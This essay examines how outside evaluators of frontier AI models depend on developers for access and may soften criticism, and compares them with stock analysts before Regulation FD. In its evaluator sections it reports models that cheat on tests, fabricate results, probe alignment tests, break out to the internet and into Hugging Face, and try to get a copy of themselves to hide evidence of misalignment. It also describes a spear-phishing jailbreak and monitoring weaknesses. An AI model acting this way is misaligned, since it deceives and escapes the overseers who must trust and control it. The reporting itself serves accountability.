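# Access dependence and the chilling of criticism among evaluators of frontier AI models

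## Who tests frontier models and on what terms they get access

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build and control them. Before releasing a new model, these companies test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network unaided. They also let some outside evaluators run their own experiments on the model or check the company's safety claims. Governments and customers treat the evaluators' results as a second opinion on the company's own.

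Evaluators mostly get to see unreleased models because developers choose to show them. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does ask the companies that sign it to give evaluators "appropriate" access, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that it does not specify what that means in practice. Access dependence means that an evaluator needs models or information that the developer may refuse or withdraw. The worry is that evaluators who need access to the next model will soften their published criticism of the company. Stock analysts who relied on company managers, and social media researchers who relied on platforms for data, worked under much the same condition years earlier.

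### The evaluators

The best-known nonprofit evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. SecureBio, another nonprofit, tests models for biological knowledge that could help someone cause an outbreak. Apollo Research looks for scheming, where a model covertly pursues aims that nobody gave it. In January 2026, Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a social mission written into its charter (Apollo Research, 2026), though people often count it among the nonprofits. It has raised money from investors and is building a monitoring product, which it plans to offer first to companies at the frontier of developing or using AI agents. Some of its future customers may therefore be developers whose models it tests.

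Other testers were commercial from the start. Irregular runs cybersecurity tests for OpenAI, and EquiStamp builds and runs evaluations for a fee. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies with official mandates, but they test unreleased models largely by agreement with the companies.

Academics have the least access. In *Early access for safety testing*, published in December 2024, OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for early access to its next models. Researchers without this access have to use the public product. Charnock and colleagues note that its safeguards can hide what the model can do, and that its usage limits may keep researchers from collecting enough runs for a statistically sound result.

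### What a developer supplies

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol using several kinds of access and information, each of which affects what an evaluator can find. It received the final model, a "railfree" version with the usual restraints removed, the model's raw reasoning, a setup guide and written answers to a questionnaire about risk.

A model that refuses to discuss a pathogen may still contain information about it, and a user who gets around the refusal will get that information. OpenAI therefore let biology and cybersecurity testers try GPT-5 both with and without its safeguards, according to the company's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

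Reasoning records, the text that a model writes while working through a problem, can change how a test result should be interpreted. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly on purpose by letting it understand that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those runs, and none of the comparison runs, its reasoning contained clear signs that it suspected a test of its alignment. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have reported a reassuring result without knowing of this reason to doubt it.

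Free usage matters because a cap on usage can make a model look less dangerous than it is. Companies meter usage in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and a long test uses tens of millions of them. OpenAI reports that when UK AISI raised the budget in one cyberattack exercise from 10 million tokens to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving.

Some reviews depend on the developer's documents and staff. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). For a later review, of a report on the risks of automated AI research, Anthropic supplied a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR. Anthropic had earlier said that working with METR required "significant science and engineering support". AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracks AI companies'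 safety practices, quoted this with some scepticism, questioning why sharing a connection to the model should be hard.

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator could leak details of a safety filter that attackers would exploit, work out a model's size from the probabilities it returns, or inadvertently carry know-how from one company to its rival. These risks are why access usually comes with restrictions. OpenAI's outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves what they publish, which it says is for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

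### Pressure short of refusal

A developer that dislikes an evaluator's work can provide the model later, cap usage, share fewer documents, or invite another evaluator next time, all without refusing access outright. Developers also do these things for ordinary business reasons, which is a large part of why retaliation is hard to identify.

In the July 2026 Axios article *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers said they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often had to share one connection with other testers, and the developer limited traffic on it, so they reached the limit before they could run a large or thorough test. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, linked these conditions to the need to stay on good terms with the companies. The article does not identify the testers who said they had less time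 or the developers they meant.

Disclosed testing windows only partly support the complaint. The blogger miclchen collected them in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* from evaluators' reports and system cards, the safety documents developers publish with a model. An AI model did the first search and miclchen spot-checked the results, so individual entries may be wrong.

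| Model | Release | Evaluator | Disclosed window |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about a week |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
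| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

One-week tests were already common in 2024 and early 2025, so the longer window for GPT-5 looks more like an exception than a former norm. The shortest window in the table is three working days, for Claude Opus 4.6, though CAISI had a week with the same model. None of the windows clearly reaches the 20 business days that the EU code treats as appropriate for most serious risks. Many tests have no published duration, so the testers who spoke to Axios may well have been describing cases missing from the table.

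Evaluators can also test less in a week than they used to. In Palazzolo's *Evaluating Models is Getting Even Harder*, researchers at a machine learning conference say that models can now work on one task for hours or days, and that measuring them can take as long. An evaluator with eight days and a shared connection may get through few such tasks.

Some evaluators have meanwhile gained time. In November 2026 Apollo Research presented a larger pilot with OpenAI, involving six evaluators over four months and covering the training, testing and internal use of the company's models. METR's *Updates* page lists two three-week exercises in 2026 in which its staff attacked the internal monitoring systems of Anthropic and then OpenAI to look for weaknesses. Access has become more uneven, and the developer decides which evaluators get a long engagement and which get a rushed week. Evaluators who spend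 four months inside a company can report more, but they also have more to lose.

An evaluator can also stop being invited back without outsiders noticing. METR tested GPT-4 and an early Claude in the first half of 2023. About a year later, AI Lab Watch concluded that METR seemed to have had no special access since, although many people in the field assumed that it did. The next test on METR's list dates from August 2024. The gap need not have been a punishment, since developers were busy and outside testing was new, but an evaluator that had lost favour would also have received no invitation.

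Security gives developers another sound reason to tighten the terms of access. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models reached the public internet and acted outside the intended limits during tests at UK AISI and at Irregular. OpenAI (2026) responded that it would review how it assesses requests for lowered safeguards and for internet access. The review is sensible, but it will make it hard for an evaluator whose next request is refused to tell whether OpenAI was being cautious or was displeased with the evaluator.

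Developers can also decide who examines an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that, as far as they knew, the only people to examine the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent".

### Access without payment

Access dependence is distinct from financial dependence, but some evaluators have both. OpenAI offers compensation to all its outside assessors, and Apollo Research generally asks for it. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) calls for a fee at market value, never contingent on the outcome. An evaluator paid on those terms could lose both income and access by offending the developer.

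METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers, but it still relies on these companies for access to their models. It is funded by donations and raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and what it calls "significant free tokens", which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. In an earlier fundraising note, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that the organisation was "definitely not immune" from incentives, and gave as examples this free access and donations from individual employees of AI companies. METR has since stopped taking those donations, but it could hardly give up the free access, because no donor can supply an unreleased model.

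Of the 15 evaluations in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, 12 are labelled "Partnership" and three "No company involvement". All three of the latter cover Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. METR adds that it occasionally tests models after release without the developer's involvement. It cannot do this with a closed model before release.

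### Softening, withholding and chilling

In a hypothetical evaluation of 50 long programming tasks, the model disables its activity log in 14 and then tells the user that the log is running. A candid evaluator would report this result in the summary and conclude that the developer's claim that it can monitor the model does not hold in this setting. An evaluator softening the report would instead include a line on page 30: "We noted some inconsistencies in logging behaviour and have shared them with the developer."

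The soft version contains nothing false, but it omits the count, the deception and the consequence for the developer's claim, and it appears where few people will read it. This is an example of softening, which means publishing a finding in weaker, vaguer or less prominent terms than the evidence warrants. If the evaluator also cuts that line, or never publishes the report, it is withholding the finding. Both terms apply whatever the cause. One possible cause is chilling, which means holding back criticism for fear of a penalty, whether or not anyone has threatened one.

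Chilling is hard to detect when access is voluntary. Evaluators can work out the risk of criticizing a company without being told, so there may be no angry email to find. Readers see only the final text and can't tell what the evaluator left out. Sometimes there is no earlier draft to compare, because the evaluator avoided the trouble by choosing a test less likely to embarrass the company. Even evaluators may not be able to say whether they dropped a harsh sentence out of prudence or because it was a bit too strong for the data.

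Silence is also weak evidence of fear because evaluators often have good reasons to leave things out. A public report should not include working instructions for getting dangerous biological information out of a model. Apollo Research starts every new project at its highest level of secrecy and redacts sensitive material from what it publishes. Evaluators may also leave out trade secrets, and METR considers it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for them. In *How We Protect Confidential Information*, METR (2026) also tells its staff not to comment on AI companies based on non-public information, and to avoid sweeping statements about them outside official communications. A METR researcher who declines to criticise OpenAI at a conference may just be following that policy.

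Evaluators also get results that are too weak to support a claim. METR tried to measure the length of task, in hours of human work, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The model cheated so often that the estimate depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts. It was about 11 hours if METR counted them as failures, 71 if it discarded them, and more than 270 if it counted them as successes. METR published all three figures and said it trusted none of them. A more cautious evaluator could have left them out in good conscience.

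However, evidence can be weak because of the terms of access. Apollo received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the release and gave no formal assessment of the model. According to Anthropic's system card, which miclchen quotes, this was because Apollo expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time. On that account, Apollo held back for lack of time, not out of fear, but Anthropic set the schedule.

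## What AI evaluators say about holding back criticism

Evaluators rarely say in public how their need for access affects what they write. One organisation, METR, has admitted leaving unflattering claims out of a report, and one individual tester, the entrepreneur and podcast host Nathan Labenz, has said he kept a finding quiet partly because he worried about his relationship with OpenAI. Labenz is the only tester publicly known to have lost access after raising concerns, though OpenAI gave a different reason for removing him. There is no documented case of a developer cutting off an evaluator over a published report.

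### How METR produced its Frontier Risk Report

METR's admission appears in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside the participating companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, could start operating without human knowledge or permission. To find out, it needed material that outsiders do not normally see. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. The companies also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast they were progressing.

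METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and could have a fact removed or reported without the company's name. METR then wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft one week before publication. It told them the draft was for notice, not approval, though it made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments. The agreements gave no company a veto over the public text. METR called this a "meaningful improvement" on earlier arrangements, which had required it to submit certain reports for approval.

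A company could also leave the project silently, for any reason, until it approved its first non-public fact for publication. METR wrote the private reports before the companies approved anything, knowing that a company could read METR's assessment of it, dislike it and drop out. The four named companies all stayed, but readers cannot know whether a fifth joined and left.

METR was similarly generous about redactions. It told readers about one only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it conceded was a subjective call. Companies also removed what METR described as "interesting pieces of color" that supported its key claims, and METR did not flag those removals. Suppose a company had told METR about an agent that deleted its own logs, then asked METR to leave that out. METR could still truthfully write that some agents conceal evidence,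 but the claim would be vaguer and easier to forget.

### What METR admitted

In a footnote to the executive summary, METR wrote that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies and that this had affected the project. It gave as examples the offer of silent exit and its "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, and left out some unflattering claims that it judged "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

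METR's admission that it left out unflattering claims is weaker than it first sounds, because any careful author would drop a claim that was both shaky and beside the point. A reader who commented under METR's post took it to mean that METR had held back such claims "to preserve working relationships", which is more than METR wrote. But METR did put the admission in a paragraph about the influence of those relationships, and it mentioned only unflattering claims. If METR would have kept an equally shaky remark in praise of a company, the report is skewed in the companies' favour, even though METR could defend each omission on its own. Outsiders can't check whether METR applied the same standard to favourable claims, because the executive summary gives neither an example nor a count of the omitted ones.

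The high bar for contesting redactions is stronger evidence, because METR attributed it directly to its relationships and because it could affect true, well-supported facts. A company that wants such a fact removed will usually succeed if the evaluator seldom objects.

Readers may lose even more when a report avoids comparisons. If three of the companies could shut down a misbehaving agent within an hour and the fourth needed two days, a report that said only that response times varied would be accurate, but a regulator would not know which company to press. There is a reasonable case for METR's choice, since the companies volunteered the information and one that disclosed more might have looked worse for it. METR would probably also have had trouble recruiting four competitors for a project that ranked them.

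METR replied that it stands by its claims and conclusions "even in light of these considerations". Nothing in the admissions suggests that METR wrote anything it did not believe. Its overall conclusion, that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations, was also not especially favourable to the companies. However, METR is defending what it published, and the admissions are mostly about what it left out or let the companies remove. METR itself wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability, and it asked for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to the assessor and to the public.

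METR was less forthcoming with its supporters. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, calls the project the most rigorous independent assessment to date of catastrophic risks from AI development, and says the depth of access let METR put bounds on the risk "without the caveats needed by previous projects". METR seems to have meant caveats about the evidence, so the statement does not contradict the footnote. But a donor who read only the progress report would not have learned about the silent exit or the omitted claims.

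This is the only documented case in which an evaluator has admitted omitting unflattering claims, and it concerns one report and an unknown number of claims. The admission does not show that METR is more timid than other evaluators, because an evaluator that omitted more without disclosing it would not be counted.

### Silence that evaluators agreed to in advance

A contract can keep an evaluator silent even when the evaluator isn't afraid to criticize. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, a 2024 statement, METR said that it had not audited GPT-4 and an early version of Claude, as some people thought. It did its evaluations of the models under a non-disclosure agreement, without "any right or responsibility" to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. There was also no formal expectation that the results would inform the decision to release the models.

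METR also said that its access had been too limited for a proper evaluation. Its team, which then belonged to the Alignment Research Center, could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for particular tasks) and never had the final version. METR published a report on the two models in March 2023, so the companies evidently allowed some disclosure, but METR would have needed their permission to disclose any damning findings.

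The terms have since improved, but unevenly. In June 2026, a month after the Frontier Risk Report, METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the reviewers would look for confidential material and not judge METR's conclusions about safety. It also says it changed no conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review. OpenAI still had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

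METR had won freedom from company approval for a report on the whole industry, but not for its evaluation of a single new product. A developer probably cares more about the product evaluation, because an unfavorable one can spoil a launch. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. That warning is useful, but it also means that METR's assurance about the review rests on OpenAI's restraint and METR's own word.

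### Fear of damaging the relationship

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios in July 2026 that companies give access to their private models voluntarily and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side". Chan saw METR's dealings with developers from the inside, and he may be freer to discuss them now that he has left. But he did not describe a threat, or a sentence that METR had cut. His remark is good evidence that evaluators feel pressure, but it gives little indication of how they respond to it.

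If Chan is right that this pressure leads to short testing windows and limited access, evaluators may accept poor conditions to keep good relations with developers, well before they have a report to soften. An evaluator that agrees to three days of testing can write an honest report that contains few findings.

Labenz gives a much more specific account in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* (2023). His company, Waymark, was an OpenAI customer and received early access to GPT-4 in August 2022. He then joined OpenAI's red team, about 30 people who tried to find dangerous behaviour in the model, and says he worked unpaid for two months at 80 hours a week. The early version would help with anything. When he posed as a radical who wanted to slow down AI, it suggested assassinating leaders of the field and named them. OpenAI later supplied a version that it expected to refuse unsafe requests,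 but this version also failed to refuse when he asked how to kill the most people possible.

Labenz told OpenAI that he supported the launch because the benefits would outweigh the harm, but that the company did not have the model under control. OpenAI thanked him for the feedback but would not tell him whether it had set any conditions for release. He consulted a few friends in AI safety research, who suggested that he talk to OpenAI's board. The board member he reached had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it.

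Another red team member whom Labenz had consulted then told OpenAI about their conversation. On a video call, OpenAI told Labenz that it had heard he was talking to people outside the company and that it was removing him from the team. By his account, OpenAI staff also told the board member that Labenz could not be trusted. OpenAI does not appear to have responded publicly to this account.

It is unclear whether OpenAI was punishing Labenz for his criticism. He had discussed an unreleased product with outsiders, and many companies would drop a tester for that. He had also already criticised the model to OpenAI's own staff, who kept him on the team until they heard about the outside conversations, which supports the company's explanation. But a board member is hardly an outsider, and OpenAI's warning about Labenz made the board member less likely to take his concerns seriously. OpenAI could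 have removed him to protect its secrets or to silence a critic, so the case counts as one documented removal with an uncertain motive. It also happened before Labenz had published anything.

Labenz's later silence is easier to interpret because he explained it. He had a prompt that got GPT-4 to carry out spear-phishing, tricking a particular person into revealing information. It had worked on every version of the model until GPT-4 Turbo, which refused the original prompt but complied with a subtler one. Labenz wrote that he had kept this quiet partly to avoid popularising a criminal use, and partly because "I've worried about damaging my relationship with OpenAI".

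This is the one documented case in which a tester attributes withholding a finding to fear, and fear was only part of his reason. OpenAI had already removed Labenz from the red team, so he can't have been afraid of losing that position. He does not say exactly what he was afraid of losing, but his company used OpenAI's models and his podcast often covered its products, so he still had reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI. He published the story in November 2023, just after the board had fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, because he trusted that in the confusion the relationship would no longer be a concern.

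A month after writing his account of OpenAI's red team project, Labenz told Rob Wiblin in *Nathan Labenz on the final push for AGI* (2023) that "there was a lot more going on than I saw" during the project, and that OpenAI had since won a lot of his trust. This makes it less likely that he exaggerated the story of his removal out of resentment. It also means he came to believe that some of his alarm in 2022 came from seeing only a narrow part of OpenAI's safety work.

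Evaluators may also go easy on a developer because they like the people who work there. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the blogger SE Gyges quotes a disclosure by METR that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR added that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself if it had to meet accountants' legal standard of independence.

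Financial rules do not address friendships. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, and METR takes no payment for its evaluations. Friendships would remain under both conditions, and under a law that guaranteed access. The disclosure shows a possible motive for restraint, but not that METR softened any particular finding.

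### Criticism that evaluators published while they had access

Evaluators with access have published unwelcome findings, which is evidence that dependence does not silence them altogether. In April 2025, METR wrote that it had tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in "a relatively short time" and only with simple agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. It expected that with more effort it could have gotten better performance from the models, so its results may have understated what they could do. TechCrunch covered the complaint in *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

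TechBriefly (2025) reported that an unnamed o3 tester called the shortened testing "reckless" and "a recipe for disaster". The article's sources said OpenAI had given them six months to review GPT-4 but less than a week for o3. They said they had found concerning capabilities in GPT-4 only after two months. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

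The difference in tone is consistent with testers choosing milder words when their names are attached. But I would not put much weight on a single pair of remarks, because the anonymous tester may have had worse conditions than METR or a lower opinion of OpenAI, and reporters tend to pick the sharpest quotation they have.

METR kept its access to OpenAI's models after complaining about o3. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists further evaluations in partnership with OpenAI in August 2025, November 2025 and June 2026. METR also kept its access after publishing *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* in June 2025, which described models that try to cheat on METR's tasks to get impossibly high scores. It also reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in 2025.

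OpenAI approved a text in which METR said it had detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In the same text, METR disclosed that the incidents OpenAI had reported to it included attempts by the model to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misalignment.

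It is less clear how much the text hurt OpenAI. According to R&D World, the company's own system card for GPT-5.6 acknowledged that the model had cheated on tasks and fabricated research results, so METR was confirming a fault that OpenAI had already admitted. METR was also reassured in one respect, reasoning that because OpenAI had caught and reported this misbehaviour, it would probably detect more dangerous tendencies too. It praised the company for monitoring its internal use of the model and sharing what it found.

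That reasoning is defensible, and METR added that it might worry more if future models seemed better behaved, because they could have learned to hide bad behavior. But METR also judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond existing models, relying partly on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. Because METR agreed with OpenAI about the main fault and commended its safety practices, the report is a weak test of whether OpenAI would tolerate a hostile one.

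The break-in at Hugging Face drew blunter language. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated how OpenAI's models had behaved and why. One of the investigators wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the attack was "a major warning shot" and might be the last one. The writer presented this as a personal opinion, not an employer's view, which gave METR and Redwood some distance from it. METR's president, Chris Painter, also gave written testimony about the incident to the US Senate in September 2026, according to METR.

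OpenAI did not shut METR out in response to any of this. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI signed agreements on November 16 with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, to work inside the company. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but noted that the arrangement fell short of Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators as much access as employees.

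Anthropic treated METR similarly. A METR staff member found several weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026, and in October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It said that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments.

These cases show that METR can report technical faults and poor testing conditions and still be invited back, but not what would happen to an evaluator that said a developer should not have released a model or had misled the public. Both companies had asked METR to attack their monitoring, and a company benefits much more from learning where its monitoring fails than from a public verdict that its managers made a reckless decision.

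The timing also made it awkward for either Anthropic or OpenAI to drop METR. Anthropic had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. METR is also prominent enough that journalists would probably notice if either company stopped working with it. A small evaluator that made the same complaints would have less protection.

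## What happened to stock analysts who depended on company managers

Sell-side analysts work for stockbrokers and investment banks. Each follows a group of companies, forecasts their earnings and advises investors whether to buy, hold or sell their shares. The analysts' employers give this research to fund managers, hoping they will place trades through the firm. Analysts can do much of the job from published accounts, but a company's managers know more than the accounts show, and until 2000 American managers had wide freedom to choose which analysts to tell. Because companies later announce their actual earnings, economists can measure how depending on managers for information affected analysts' forecasts.

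A private conversation could give an analyst anything from a precise estimate of earnings per share to a general remark about the market, according to the University of Washington's *Stock analysts likely punished for unfavorable recommendations* (2006). An analyst who heard that sales had slipped in the last weeks of a quarter could correct a forecast before rivals did. Accuracy helped analysts' careers. The magazine *Institutional Investor* asks money managers to rate analysts each year, and Hong and Kubik note that the top three analysts in each industry are highly rewarded.

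Managers could also withdraw access quietly. Dawn Matsumoto, an accounting researcher at the university, said their methods included barring an analyst from meetings, cancelling appointments, ignoring phone calls, and refusing to take the analyst's questions on a conference call. Each of these can have an innocent explanation, as can a model that arrives late or a shared connection in AI testing.

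### Why a slanted forecast can be more accurate

Economists had long known that analysts' forecasts were too high on average, and many took this as a sign of irrationality. *Rationality and Analysts' Forecast Bias* (Lim, 2001) explained how the optimism could be rational. It assumes that an analyst wants only to be accurate and tries to minimize the expected squared difference between forecast and result. This expected error is the sum of the squared bias, which comes from any deliberate slant, and the variance, which comes from what the analyst does not know. If managers give better information to optimistic analysts, adding some optimism increases the squared bias but reduces the variance.

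An invented example shows how the trade works. Suppose an analyst adds b cents per share of optimism to a forecast, and the expected squared error is

b² + 4 − 1.2b

The b² is the error added by the slant, the 4 is the variance for an analyst who gets no favours, and 1.2b is the reduction in variance from the managers' extra information. The error is lowest where 2b = 1.2, so the best slant is 0.6 cents. The error is then 0.36 + 4 − 0.72 = 3.64, compared with 4 for an unbiased analyst, so the slanted forecast is more accurate. If the analyst flatters managers more than this, the error rises again, reaching 4 at 1.2 cents and exceeding it beyond that.

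Krause (2024), in *Financial analyst access to company information*, gives a general version. The analyst sees a signal of a share's value P with some noise ε added. The best slant is

b = −½ × (dσ²<sub>ε</sub>/db) × (σ²<sub>P</sub> / (σ²<sub>P</sub> + σ²<sub>ε</sub>))²

where σ²<sub>P</sub> is the variance of the value and σ²<sub>ε</sub> the variance of the noise. The term dσ²<sub>ε</sub>/db is the rate at which the noise changes as the analyst becomes more flattering. It is negative if managers reward optimism, which makes b positive. If managers treat all analysts alike it is zero, and so is the best slant. For a given reward, the formula also implies more slant where the value is more uncertain, because private information then removes more error. Krause's commentary has the slant falling with uncertainty, but the algebra does not support that.

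Krause concludes that the slanted report is also best for investors because it has the smallest error. That is true for an investor who cares equally about errors in both directions, but not for a reader who needs to know whether a company will cross a threshold.

Suppose the company in the example must earn 50 cents a share to keep a bank loan, and forecast errors follow a bell curve. If the company is going to earn 49 cents, the unbiased analyst wrongly predicts 50 or more about 31% of the time, and the slanted analyst about 41%. If it is going to earn 51 cents, the unbiased analyst wrongly predicts a shortfall 31% of the time, and the slanted analyst only 19%. The slanted analyst makes slightly fewer mistakes in total, but more of them falsely reassure the bank, which is the kind of mistake that costs it money.

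A bank that knew the size of the slant could subtract 0.6 cents from every forecast. Its expected squared error would then be 3.28, lower than if it used either forecast without adjustment. But readers rarely know how much a particular analyst has slanted a forecast, and the amount varies between analysts and companies.

AI evaluators mostly answer threshold questions, such as whether a model could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. An evaluator who slightly favours the developer in exchange for deeper access might understand the model better than a stricter rival and still be more likely to call a dangerous model safe. Readers would also find the slant harder to remove from a written report than from a numerical forecast, where they can subtract a known bias.

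Lim reported that individual analysts' forecasts fitted the model's predictions, including which analysts would be most optimistic and about which companies. This supports the model but doesn't prove it, because analysts had other reasons to be optimistic. Hong and Kubik point out that stockbrokers want optimistic forecasts because such forecasts attract new buyers, who pay commissions, whereas few investors are willing to bet that a stock will fall. To separate these motives, researchers had to check whether analysts who pleased managers were rewarded with more information.

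### Whether managers rewarded agreeable analysts

Chen and Matsumoto (2006), in *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations*, compared the accuracy of each analyst's earnings forecasts before and after the analyst changed a recommendation, using roughly 20,000 recommendations from September 1993 to June 2002. They measured accuracy relative to other analysts following the same company. They could not observe private conversations between analysts and managers, but an analyst's relative accuracy should improve if managers start telling that analyst more.

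Analysts' forecast accuracy improved on average both for those who upgraded a company and for those who downgraded it, but it improved significantly more for the upgraders. Because this compares analysts with their own earlier record, it is unlikely that upgraders were simply better at the job. How often analysts issued forecasts independently of their peers followed the same pattern. Accuracy data alone cannot rule out the possibility that analysts who had just advised clients to sell might have put less effort into their next forecast.

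*The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts' Access to Management and Survival* (Ke and Yu, 2006) examined whether managers wanted analysts' forecasts to be too high or too low, a question on which earlier researchers had made conflicting assumptions. Ke and Yu expected managers to want high forecasts early in the year, which support the share price, and low ones just before the earnings announcement, which let the company beat expectations and tend to lift the price again. Executives can usually sell their own shares only after an announcement, so they gain from both.

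The main sample covered 7,871 analysts from 1983 to mid-2000. Each of its 228,904 observations was for one analyst, one company and one year, and was sorted by whether the analyst's first and last forecasts for that year turned out too high.

| First forecast | Last forecast | Share of cases | Accuracy of last forecast, against the bottom row | Risk of losing the job, against the bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
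| Too high | Not too high | 26% | Higher | Lower |
| Too high | Too high | 34% | Lower | No clear difference |
| Not too high | Not too high | 31% | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Not too high | Too high | 9% | (baseline) | (baseline) |

Only the analysts who started high and finished low did better on both counts. Their last forecasts scored about 6.5 points higher for accuracy than the rest, on a scale from 0 to 100 where 50 is average for the analysts following a company. Moving from one side of the true figure to the other does not by itself explain this accuracy, because the forecasts in the bottom row did that too and were less accurate.

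The effect on jobs was smaller. About 15% of analysts a year left the profession or moved from a large broker to a small one, which Ke and Yu counted as being fired. Analysts who used the favoured pattern for an extra quarter of the companies they followed had a risk of being fired about one percentage point lower. The difference was about 1.5 points when insiders were selling heavily, which gave managers the most to gain from the pattern, and earnings were hard to predict, which gave analysts the most to gain from inside information. A typical improvement in accuracy lowered the risk by nearly four points. Employers thus seem to have cared much more about analysts' accuracy than about whether they pleased managers, although pleasing managers also helped analysts to be accurate.

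Ke and Yu acknowledge that their results are associations, and that some of the analysts they counted as fired may have left for better jobs. Their data also fit poorly with the simple version of Lim's model. Analysts who stayed optimistic all year were less accurate than the baseline group, and those more optimistic than their peers were more likely to lose their jobs. Hong and Kubik, by contrast, had found that optimism helped analysts' careers.

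Other researchers doubt the access explanation. Eames and Glover (2017), in *Earnings Predictability And Broker-Analysts' Earnings Forecast Bias*, observe that it requires managers to prefer optimism, yet forecasts usually fall to a level that companies can beat, which suggests that managers prefer pessimism near the announcement. Ke and Yu plausibly answer that managers want optimism first and pessimism later. But Aiolfi, Rodriguez and Timmermann (2008), in *Do Analysts Trade off Bias and Uncertainty?*, show that much of the fall could happen without any exchange of favours late in the year. In their model, analysts lose more from a forecast that is too low than from one that is too high, so they add a margin of optimism that shrinks as they learn more. For companies in the Dow Jones index, the typical forecast error fell from 12 cents a share in forecasts made a year ahead to under three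 cents in those made a month ahead, and the optimism disappeared or slightly reversed.

The start-high, finish-low pattern is therefore weak evidence of favour-seeking on its own. The stronger evidence is that analysts who followed it were also more accurate the next year, at least in their annual forecasts, and that they benefited more where executives were selling shares. A fall in uncertainty alone would not obviously explain why the benefits were larger in those cases.

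### How Regulation Fair Disclosure works

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, adopted Regulation Fair Disclosure (Regulation FD) in August 2000, and it took effect on October 23. The rule banned managers from rewarding analysts with private tips, though analysts could still write what they liked and managers could still dislike it.

The rule applies to companies that must file public reports with the SEC, though it exempts most foreign ones. It covers disclosures by senior officials and by any employee or agent who regularly talks to investors or analysts, such as investor relations staff. A company does not usually breach the rule if an engineer accidentally tells a neighbour something confidential.

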